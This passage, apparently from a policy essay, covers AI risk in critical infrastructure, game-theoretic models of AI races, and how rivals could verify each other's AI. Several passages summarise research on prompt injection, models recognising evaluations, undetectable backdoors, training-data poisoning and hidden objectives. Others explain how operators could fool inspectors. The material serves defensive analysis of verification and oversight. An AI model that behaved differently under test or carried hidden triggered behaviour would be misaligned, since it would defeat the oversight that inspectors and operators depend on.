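The attack does not change the error that the alarm measures, but it gives the operator a false picture of the grid. It is harder to carry out on a real grid because the equations are more complicated and few attackers control that many meters.

This attack works without any AI in the grid. AI might help detect it, since a model trained on years of data could flag an estimate that does not fit the weather or the time of day. But learned models have a similar weakness. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, chosen changes to an image can make a model misclassify it, and the same methods work on other kinds of data. An operator who replaces a simple alarm with a model may catch more ordinary errors but still miss an error that an attacker designed to fool the model.

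Large language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model reads. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Prompt injection has no complete fix yet, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The one-way connection that CISA and its partners prefer would keep a manipulated model from acting on the equipment, but a person who trusted the model's advice could still make the wrong change.

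### Dependence on a few suppliers

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so hospitals, banks and utilities that want the best AI will often share a supplier. If that supplier's service fails, they all lose it at once. AI services also depend on other companies. A Cloudflare failure in 2025 took ChatGPT offline, and Protos' *LIVE* (2026) reports that a Microsoft failure in November 2026 broke connections to AI services from OpenAI and Anthropic.

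Using two AI suppliers protects an operator if one goes offline, but it offers less protection against bad answers, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A utility that has one model check another's work should therefore expect the check to miss more errors than the models' separate error rates suggest.

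A country that trails in AI may have an advantage if it runs an older open-weight model on its own computers, because it can keep using the model when the developer's service fails or the developer withdraws the model. Operators in the leading country could do the same, but they would have to give up some of the capability that made their country the leader.

### When a later adopter can overtake

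Jackson asks whether the costs of AI incidents could let a country that adopts AI later do better in the long run. He compares the winner of the race to advanced AI with a runner-up that gets the same technology later and receives the same benefits, but has 5 per cent lower incident costs because it manages risk better. The 5 per cent figure is hypothetical, and he uses it to show that a small difference can add up.

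The time the runner-up needs to catch up follows from simple algebra. Let T be the leader's head start in years, b the yearly benefit of AI to either country, and c the leader's yearly cost from incidents. When the runner-up has been using AI for t years, the leader has gained (T + t)(b − c) in total and the runner-up has gained t(b − 0.95c). The two totals are equal when

t = T(b − c) / (0.05c)

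The table uses invented figures, with a head start of three years and a yearly benefit of 100.

| Leader's yearly incident cost | Years for the runner-up to catch up |
|---|---|
| 20 | 240 |
| 50 | 60 |
| 80 | 15 |
| 90 | 6.7 |
| 98 | 1.2 |

The runner-up catches up soon only if incidents destroy nearly all of the benefit. If they destroy 98 of the leader's 100 units of benefit each year, the leader keeps 2 a year and has accumulated 6 by the time the runner-up adopts AI. The runner-up then keeps 6.9 a year and catches up in just over a year. If incidents destroy only 20 units, the leader is 240 ahead and the runner-up gains 1 a year, so catching up takes 240 years. A shorter head start reduces the catch-up time proportionally. When incidents destroy half of the leader's benefit, the runner-up needs 60 years to catch up if it adopts AI three years after the leader, but only 10 if it adopts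 six months after.

If costs exceed benefits, the leader loses money every year and the runner-up is ahead from the day it starts. But with a 5 per cent saving, the runner-up avoids a loss only while the leader's costs are below about 105 for every 100 of benefits. Above that, a country would do better not to adopt AI at all, unless other countries' accidents would affect it anyway.

Jackson describes the costs of incidents so far as relatively modest. That would put today's world near the top of the table, where the head start matters far more than the 5 per cent. Critical infrastructure may differ from the rest of the economy, because a single long blackout could cost more than many years of ordinary savings. Nobody has good figures for either the benefits or the costs of AI in these systems.

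The model's most important simplification is that neither country's costs change over time. Jackson assumes this to keep the example simple, but it means that the leader learns nothing from its accidents, whereas real operators do learn from theirs. Suppose the leader's cost starts at 98 and falls by 5 per cent a year for three years. By the time the runner-up starts, the leader has gained about 20 and its yearly cost is down to 84. A runner-up whose cost stays at 93.1, 5 per cent below the leader's original figure, will never catch up.

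The runner-up may also learn from the leader's accidents. Jackson expects late adopters to benefit in this way from accidents that early adopters suffer. If the runner-up could copy every lesson and still keep its costs 5 per cent below the leader's, it would catch up in about five years. But a control room's experience of working with a model is harder to copy than a published accident report or a better design.

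Operators also keep some lessons to themselves. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, suggested that fear of shareholder lawsuits might be one reason companies had said so little about the November outages. This secrecy makes it harder for rivals to learn from American failures, but it hinders the next American hospital or utility that installs the same software just as much.

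## Why a rival's unsafe systems endanger the leader

A careful country can test its own AI, release updates in stages and keep its engineers in practice, but it cannot do any of this for its rival. If the rival's failures do damage abroad, the leader may suffer from systems it never bought and cannot inspect.

### Technology Roulette

Danzig made this argument seven years before his interview on cyber advantage, in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Writing for military and intelligence officials, he accepted their reasons for seeking technological superiority over every potential adversary but denied that superiority amounts to security. Judging from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he expected complex new technologies, including AI, to bring accidents, sabotage and unforeseen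 effects, and thought the American military would sometimes lose control of what it built.

Deterrence, the usual argument for superiority, can prevent deliberate attacks but not accidents, because it works by changing an adversary's decisions. As Danzig put it, deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Fear of American retaliation may stop a foreign general from attacking a power grid, but it does not fix the bugs in his own software.

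Other countries also tend to acquire a new technology soon after the leader does. Danzig expected many of them to have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets than the United States. Each American advance would give similar power to less careful countries and increase the number of complex systems that can interact. He concluded that pursuing superiority increases the risk of losing control, though he thought nobody could reliably estimate the size of that risk. He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, to design systems that recover well from failure, and to help opponents keep control of their own systems.

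The leading country is not always the more careful one. The EternalBlue exploit leaked from an American agency, and about 15,000 American airmen died in accidents inside the United States during the Second World War, when the air forces were expanding rapidly. But one country's carelessness matters to another only to the extent that the damage crosses the border, and those crashes did almost no harm to other countries.

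### How much of the damage crosses the border

Let D be the damage that a serious incident does to the country where it happens. Let p be the leader's chance of such an incident in a year, q the rival's chance, and s the spillover, the share of the damage from one country's incident that falls on the other. The leader's expected yearly loss is

D(p + s·q)

Suppose each country starts with a 10 per cent chance of an incident, which would do damage D in the country where it happens and half as much in the other. The leader's expected loss is 0.15D. If it cuts its own chance to 1 per cent, its expected loss falls to 0.06D, five sixths of which comes from the rival. Perfect safety at home would reduce that loss by only another 0.01D.

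The rival's expected loss is D(q + s·p). Subtracting the leader's loss from it gives the leader's relative advantage:

D(1 − s)(q − p)

The table shows what happens at three levels of spillover when the leader cuts p from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and q stays at 10 per cent.

| Spillover, s | Leader's loss before | Leader's loss after | Share of the remaining loss that comes from the rival | Leader's relative advantage after |
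|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.105D | 0.015D | 33% | 0.086D |
| 0.5 | 0.15D | 0.06D | 83% | 0.045D |
| 1 | 0.20D | 0.11D | 91% | 0 |

The leader's effort reduces its expected loss by 0.09D in every row, so the absolute gain is always worth having. Its advantage over its rival depends on spillover. When little damage crosses the border, most of the leader's remaining risk comes from its own systems, and it is much safer than its rival. When all the damage crosses, the two countries bear the same expected loss, even though the rival has ten times as many incidents.

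Nobody has measured s for real systems, but they can be roughly ranked by their physical connections. Separate power grids rank near the bottom. A blackout in a Chinese province cannot spread to Ohio because no power line joins them, although it may stop a factory that supplies American companies. Neighbouring rivals can be more exposed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania kept their grids synchronised with Russia's until February 2025, when they joined the continental European system.

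How far harm spreads through shared software varies more. The CrowdStrike failure had little effect in China, but NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies on several continents. AI agents could also do harm across borders if their developer lost control of them, since they can reach any computer open to the internet.

Nuclear early warning has the highest spillover. If a country mistakes a technical fault for an attack and launches its missiles, most of the immediate damage falls on the country it targets. A spillover of 1 may be too low, because the target could suffer more than the country whose system failed.

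### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded after operators lost control of it during a safety test. The design was unstable at low power, and its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Soviet specialists knew of these problems from earlier incidents but had not properly warned the operators. The reactor also lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western ones.

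Two days after the Chernobyl accident, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected radioactive material on a colleague's shoes. The Soviet government announced the accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it. The fallout left significant amounts of caesium on more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe. Over 70 per cent of that area was in what are now Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, so the country that caused the accident suffered most. But British officials also had to restrict the sale of sheep from contaminated uplands, and they lifted the last controls only in 2012.

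The United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, received only traces of fallout from Chernobyl. The spread of fallout depended on distance and wind, so Welsh farmers suffered more damage than Americans did, and the safety of Western reactors did nothing to protect those farmers.

The Chernobyl accident also changed nuclear programmes in countries that did not use the Soviet design. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. Poland abandoned its first nuclear power station during construction. In the United States, rising costs and the Three Mile Island accident had already ended orders for new reactors, so Chernobyl's effect there is hard to judge.

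The formula leaves out this kind of loss because D counts only the damage from an accident, not the benefits that other countries give up afterwards. Those benefits can include safety. Some of the electricity that Italy and Poland might have produced in reactors came from fossil fuels, whose air pollution also kills people. Similarly, a serious AI accident in a rival's hospitals could turn voters in the leading country against a well-tested system that was saving lives. But public alarm could also prompt a useful review of systems that officials had wrongly assumed to be safe.

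### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

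Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Petrov could only report what he saw, and the Soviet leadership would probably have waited for radar to confirm an attack. But relations were unusually bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and NATO was about to put fast Pershing II missiles in West Germany, so Soviet commanders feared they would have very little warning of a real attack.

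The engineer Nancy Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, points out that none of the false alarms in nuclear command systems over the past 50 years led to a loss. This record is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the chance of an accidental war had been 5 per cent every year, the world would still have had about one chance in thirteen of avoiding one for 50 years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about six in ten.

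American technology had similar faults. In November 1979, American computers showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused more false alarms. The United States could work on these problems itself, but it could not repair a Soviet satellite system that it knew little about, even though American cities would have been the targets if Soviet leaders had believed that system's false alarm. New American missiles may also have raised the risk by making Soviet leaders more inclined to believe it.

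Danzig doubts that keeping people in the loop offers much protection, and expects the benefit to decline. Petrov is at least a partial counterexample. He could doubt the computer's warning because he had separate evidence from radar and knew how a real attack was likely to look. If AI combined the data from all the sensors into one recommendation, a future officer might have nothing to check it against. But a well-tested model might recognise a reflection that the 1983 software mistook for a missile, so AI could make a rival's early warning more or less reliable.

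### Racing and the choice of precautions

The spillover formula treats q, the rival's chance of an incident, as fixed. But the Soviet case suggests that pressure from the leader can change it. Several researchers have used game theory to work out how a race affects the precautions each side takes.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build a powerful AI as a trade-off between speed and safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution, k, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus k wins, and its AI works with probability k and causes a disaster with probability 1 − k. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

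Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect k(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability k. To overtake, it has to cut its own precautions to just below k − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. It will accept defeat as long as

k(1 − e) ≥ k − Δ, or k ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore takes precautions only up to Δ/e, because any more would slow it enough to make overtaking worthwhile for the second team. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e.

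| Leader's lead, Δ | Chance of disaster when e = 1 | Chance of disaster when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, closer competition is more dangerous because a team with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it. Lower enmity helps because the second team is less desperate to overtake the leader. The model's results are not forecasts, since a lead of 0.5 has no equivalent in months.

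Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can increase the danger, because teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions drastically. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent when every team knows them all. With five teams, the chances are 80 and 83 per cent.

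This result relies on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. When a small advantage no longer guarantees victory, a team gains less by cutting precautions. It can then be safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, because some discover that they are far apart and compete less. Their example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) raises the same worry about AI, arguing that the perception of a race may do more harm than falling behind, because it makes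 every country rush to deploy unsafe systems.

### What a comfortable lead assumes about the rival

Armstrong's model supports a common argument for staying well ahead, that only a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Anthropic could give defenders early access to Mythos Preview partly because no competitor had released anything comparable. Even with that lead, the White House shortened its planned review of such models, and a country only a few weeks ahead would probably have allowed even less time.

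But a careful leader is safe only if its rival's systems are harmless to it. In their model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winning team's AI can cause a disaster. That assumption may suit a race to build a single, decisive AI, but it doesn't suit infrastructure, because the country in second place will also run AI in its grids, banks and warning systems for years.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension of their model and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter to the shared risk. A state that takes precautions still falls back in the race, but it now gets only part of the benefit, because the other side can cause the disaster anyway. If both sides contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its highest and neither knows its own capability, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered.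 High spillover can therefore make the leader less careful too.

The argument also assumes that a rival far enough behind will give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine when a state deploys a technology before it has learned to control the risks, in a setting where a disaster caused by either side harms both. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state waits unless it catches up. If the two sides are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it takes risks with safety for a chance to win.

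An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that the state behind is sure to lose if it waits, that losing would do it harm e, and that a disaster would do it harm 1. If it deploys a rushed system, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 per cent chance of losing. The expected harm from rushing is then 0.1 + 0.5e, which is less than e whenever e is above 0.2. If the state is so far behind that rushing gives it only a 5 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.85e, and it rushes only when e is above about 0.67.

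A close race can therefore be safer than one where a capable, hostile rival is somewhat behind, because a rival that has caught up can deploy a better-understood system. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. In their model, the second team gives up whenever the leader keeps its precautions low enough, whereas in Stafford's model the trailing team can still win by taking a risk that endangers both sides.

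The limited experimental evidence suggests that losing ground makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but a growing risk to the player who made them. Across three versions with different maximum levels of risk, players' choices depended on how the race was going, not on the size of the risk or their general attitude to risk. A government has advisers and more time to think, but it may also have more to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI.

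A danger that both sides recognise could instead make them slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance. Once the more capable AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The authors think the results might also apply to the United States and China. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises them, the firms can race endlessly only if the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden. The firms may keep racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

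In Stafford's model, safety research can backfire if neither side is yet using the most dangerous version of a technology, because making it somewhat safer may persuade them to start. An improvement that halves the danger of each use but triples the number of uses raises the total danger by half. If both sides already use the technology as much as they can, making it safer reduces the total danger.

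China's best AI was only months behind America's in 2026, so China is closer to the capable rival in Stafford's model than to one that would give up. Game theory cannot predict how Beijing would behave, because nobody knows how bad its leaders think losing would be. A much longer American lead might persuade them to stop competing, but a slightly longer one might only make a gamble more attractive. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the danger in Armstrong's model, and in Stafford's it makes a rival less willing to gamble.

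## Checking the safety of systems that a rival controls

The leading country needs an estimate of q, the rival's yearly chance of a serious incident, to know how much danger it faces from the rival and whether it has a safety advantage. It can test its own systems, but it depends on verification to assess the rival's. Verification means gathering enough evidence to trust a claim about a system someone else controls.

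CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to independently attest to a system's key properties. These include how its developer trained it, what it can do, and whether anyone tested its safety properly. Most verification research concerns possible treaties on large AI models. For infrastructure, the verifier also has to know how a model behaves once an operator connects it to pumps or breakers.

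### From the test to the control room

Suppose two rivals share a power grid, as Russia and the Baltic states did until 2025, and one lets an AI model decide which lines to disconnect in an emergency. A bad decision could black out both countries, so the neighbour asks for evidence that the model is safe. The operator hands over a copy, and the neighbour's engineers test it.

The engineers need to know that the system they are checking is the one the operator uses. A dishonest operator could give them a safe model and run another. It could also fail to disclose part of the system, such as a second model that takes over at night. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that negative claims are much harder to prove than positive ones. A government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it cannot demonstrate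 that it has no hidden system elsewhere.

A cryptographic fingerprint can help check whether the installed model is the same as the tested copy. It is a short number calculated from the model's file, and changing a single character of the file changes the number. Two files with the same fingerprint match, but the operator owns the control room's computer and could program it to report the expected number while it runs something else.

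The tests also have to resemble real use, which the operator understands better than the engineers do. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models may be able to recognise tests too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. An operator who knows the questions in advance can also train a model to pass the test.

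Even a perfect test covers only the version that the inspectors saw. The owner can change a device after they leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. The change may be an innocent mistake, like CrowdStrike's faulty update, which nobody could have predicted by inspecting its customers' computers beforehand. If an operator updates its software every month and each inspection takes three months, the inspectors' certificate will always be out of date by the time they issue it.

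An operator who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, and will look for the weakest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore judges a verification scheme by its weakest part. For example, even excellent tests of a model give little assurance if nobody can show that the control room runs that model.

### How many clean trials it takes

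Suppose that the operator is honest and the engineers have the right model. If it fails with probability f each time it acts, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The engineers want to rule out any value of f for which a clean run would be unlikely, meaning a chance below 5 per cent. The boundary is where

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

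f ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 weeks |
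| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 years |

A controller that acts once a minute acts about 526,000 times a year. If it failed once in a million actions, it would fail about once every two years, and a country with 1,000 such controllers would have more than 500 failures a year. A model whose failures could black out a region would need a far lower failure rate, and far more trials to confirm it.

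Engineers can run simulated trials much faster than one a minute, but the trials have to be independent. If engineers generate three million trials from recordings of 100 days on the grid, they have tested the model on only 100 days of weather. If there was no ice storm on those days, there will be none in the trials.

The arithmetic also makes it hard to compare two countries. Suppose the leader runs three million trials on its own model and its rival allows 3,000 on a similar one, all without a failure. The leader can say that its own failure rate is below one in a million and that its rival's is below one in a thousand. Those limits differ only because the rival allowed fewer tests, so the rival's model might be just as good or better.

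### Rare inputs and hidden behaviour

Random testing can miss ordinary failures that need several conditions at once. Suppose a model goes wrong only when demand is extreme, a line is down and a sensor has frozen, and each of these happens on one day in 100. If testers draw the three conditions independently, they will see all three together on average once in a million simulated days. On a real grid, one cold night can cause all three, so the failure is much more likely in use than in the tests.

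The problem is far worse when an attacker can choose the input. Suppose a hidden behaviour starts only when a 64-bit number in a message has one particular value. There are about 18 billion billion possible values, so three million random trials have about one chance in six trillion of including the right one. Testing every value at a million trials a second would take about 585,000 years. The 3/n bound would still be correct for random messages, but anyone who knew the value could trigger the behaviour on the first try. Random trials without a failure are therefore evidence of safety, but give almost no evidence that the system is secure against an attacker.

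Inspectors could examine the model itself for a backdoor, but there are theoretical limits to what they can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In one version, the model behaves normally unless its input contains something like a valid digital signature. Anyone with the secret key can add this signature to any input through very slight changes, and so control the model's answer. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the model could not feasibly find even one input on which it differs from a clean version.

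For some simple types of model, the researchers also proved that even an inspector with all the parameters and the training data could not tell a backdoored model from a clean one. They did not prove this for the large neural networks behind today's chatbots, and nobody has shown that a government has used such a backdoor. But the proof means that an inspection that finds no backdoor cannot, in general, rule one out.

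Researchers have made progress against cruder backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that looks for traces a backdoor leaves in a language model and tries to reconstruct the phrase that sets it off. The scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to clean some models without finding the backdoor, by combining a model's answers to many related inputs. Their method works only where the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern.

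The access auditors have makes a large difference to what they find, so an operator who lets a rival only chat with a system is offering the weakest kind of inspection. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

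A rival might also be unaware of a backdoor in its own model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to give language models a simple backdoor, even when one model was more than 20 times larger than another. A government could therefore truthfully say that it had put no backdoor in the model its grid uses, even if the model contained one.

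Mathematical proof can replace random trials when the model is small enough. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved some safety properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose neural networks had 300 artificial neurons each. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes such methods as inadequate for language models and for complex agents that deal with people. An operator can also put a conventional controller between the model and the equipment to block any command outside fixed limits. Inspectors would then mainly need to trust the controller, which is far simpler than the model. But the controller would not stop a harmful command within those limits, such as one to disconnect a permitted power line at the worst moment.

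### What nuclear inspectors could count

Nuclear arms control gave inspectors an easier task. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Every missile had an identification number. Inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, and their hosts could cover the warheads to hide the design. Miscounting one or two warheads would not have changed the military balance.

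Software cannot be counted in this way, because two identical computers can run different models and an operator can switch between models in seconds without changing anything visible. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* distinguishes methods that need little or no access, methods that need a suspected country's permission, and methods that rely on rules about hardware. Satellite images, which need no permission, can help locate a large data centre, but they cannot show which model a water company uses.

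The nuclear treaties also did not require inspectors to judge whether the other side's systems were safe, which is what matters most to a state worried about accidents. An American who counted Soviet missiles correctly would have learned nothing about the satellite software that mistook sunlight for an attack in 1983.

Access can also end. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An old missile count remains useful for a while because missiles take years to build, but an inspection of software may be out of date after the next update.

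In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors could not tell them apart without learning military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisably different, for example by running on distinct hardware. This might help keep military models out of civilian power stations, but it would not show that the civilian models worked safely.

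### Why inspection can make a country less secure

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one state that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the other's security. If the inspecting state needs more information than the inspected state can safely reveal, they can't agree on inspections, even if both want an arms control agreement.

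Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. Foreign governments could have used that information to attack his regime. An honest power company also has good reasons to keep a rival's engineers out of its control room. Refusing inspection is therefore ambiguous evidence, though Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat it as a sign of cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

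An infrastructure system's safety file can also help someone attack it. A good file for the model that disconnects power lines would describe the readings it depends on, the conditions in which it makes mistakes, when people take over, and which substations have no backup. A regulator needs all of this to judge the risk, but a saboteur could use it to choose where and when to strike. Bucknall and colleagues warn that even estimating the danger that AI-enabled cyberattacks pose to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and that inspectors in data centres could learn about weaknesses in the hardware.

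The longer a utility takes to patch its flaws, the longer the inspectors' government could exploit them. Suppose that inspectors find 20 flaws in a rival's utility and report them honestly, and that the utility patches half of its open flaws each year. After six months, about 14 will still be open, and the inspectors' government will know where they are. The utility will be safer than before from accidents and ordinary criminals, but it may be less secure against that government.

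A lead in AI probably makes rivals less willing to accept inspection. A state with better models can search a rival's code and documents for flaws faster, so the same files would help it more in planning an attack. Rivals therefore have reason to reveal the least to the country that is furthest ahead. If so, a growing lead could make the leader less certain whether its infrastructure is safer than theirs.

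Several things can ease the trade-off. A test that gives only a yes or no reveals much less than a tour of the plant. Harack and colleagues point out that inspection gives away nothing new if foreign spies already have the information it would reveal. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that when governments expect each other to cheat, domestic change such as a new leader can lead them to take a calculated risk on intensive inspection.

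### Current proposals

Most proposals for verifying AI are meant for treaties between states, and few researchers have tested them against a determined opponent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses published descriptions to rate the readiness of 20 mechanisms, and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table combines some of those ratings with other researchers' views on test sites and incident reports.

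| Proposal | What it could show about a deployed system | Readiness | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware records | Which model a machine has loaded | Needs research before it can withstand a hostile state | Ansari |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a large site does | Usable now for coarse estimates | Ansari |
| Neutral test site | Whether a submitted model passes agreed tests | Work could start now, but security problems are unsolved | Harack and colleagues |
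| Inspectors | Equipment, connections and backups on the day of a visit | Usable now | Ansari |
| Shared incident reporting | Failures in real use that the operator discloses | A promising area for rivals to develop standards together | Bucknall and colleagues |

### Secure hardware records

A secure chip could let inspectors detect when an operator's computer reports a false fingerprint. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip loads a model, it calculates the model's fingerprint and signs it with the key, and the inspectors check the signature. The operator cannot forge the signature without extracting the key. Some of NVIDIA's recent AI chips already have a commercial version called confidential computing, which also hides data from the machine's owner.

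Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, which is difficult when most advanced AI chips are American designs. They would also have to assume that the owner could not break into a chip kept in its own building. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but not for secrets that a great power would try hard to steal. Because no chip can resist every attack, Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

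Separate devices attached to the chips could avoid the need to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the traffic of a group of AI machines so both sides could check it later. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an NVIDIA H200 chip draws to check what its owner says it is doing. Ansari notes that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that nobody has systematically tested such methods on operators who disguise their work.

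These proposals suit large data centres better than pumps and breakers. Baker and colleagues consider only AI that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, and they expect the power use of small deployments to fall within the margin of error of power meters. A model in a substation may run on one small computer. Such computers can have secure areas too, but Ansari cites tests that keep finding flaws in the types of secure area that small devices use.

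Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few important sites in about one year. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even after five years. A substation controller is less secret than a weapon, but it poses the same technical problem of knowing what a small device is running long after inspectors have left.

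One of the more speculative ideas from Harack and colleagues is to bind a model to a device so that the device can run no other model. This would solve the software update problem by preventing updates, but the operator could then not fix flaws found later. Another idea is for the chip to shut down or slow down when it detects a breach of the rules. As Harack and colleagues acknowledge, operators of critical infrastructure might not tolerate that, since the safeguard could itself cause a blackout.

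### Neutral test sites

Rivals could test their models in a data centre in a third country. Both sides would inspect the building and its machines, and either could erase the data if the other tried to seize it. One side would supply the model and the other the tests, and the computer would report only whether the model had passed. Keeping the model and the tests secret would stop the owner from training the model to pass and the testers from searching it for weaknesses.

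Some parts of this checking already work. Harack reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran a demonstration in which they examined each other's code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data. All three wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it is weak evidence that the method would work between hostile states. Harack and colleagues say that nobody has publicly shown how to make a data centre for these checks secure enough for state secrets.

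If the automatic tests raised a doubt, human assessors could examine the evidence inside the building and report only a yes or no to each question. But their memories can't be wiped like a computer's, so they could later reveal what they saw. Companies have accepted some risk of this kind before, as Huawei did when it let British experts examine its source code. For very sensitive systems, Harack and colleagues consider strictly controlling what assessors do afterwards, such as by banning them from working for any government or leading AI company for several years.

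Testing at a neutral site can show that a particular model passed particular tests, but not that the rival's hospitals run that model or give it data similar to the test data. It would be most useful together with a trustworthy fingerprint of the model running in the hospital, and the fingerprint is the part that needs more research.

### Inspectors and incident reports

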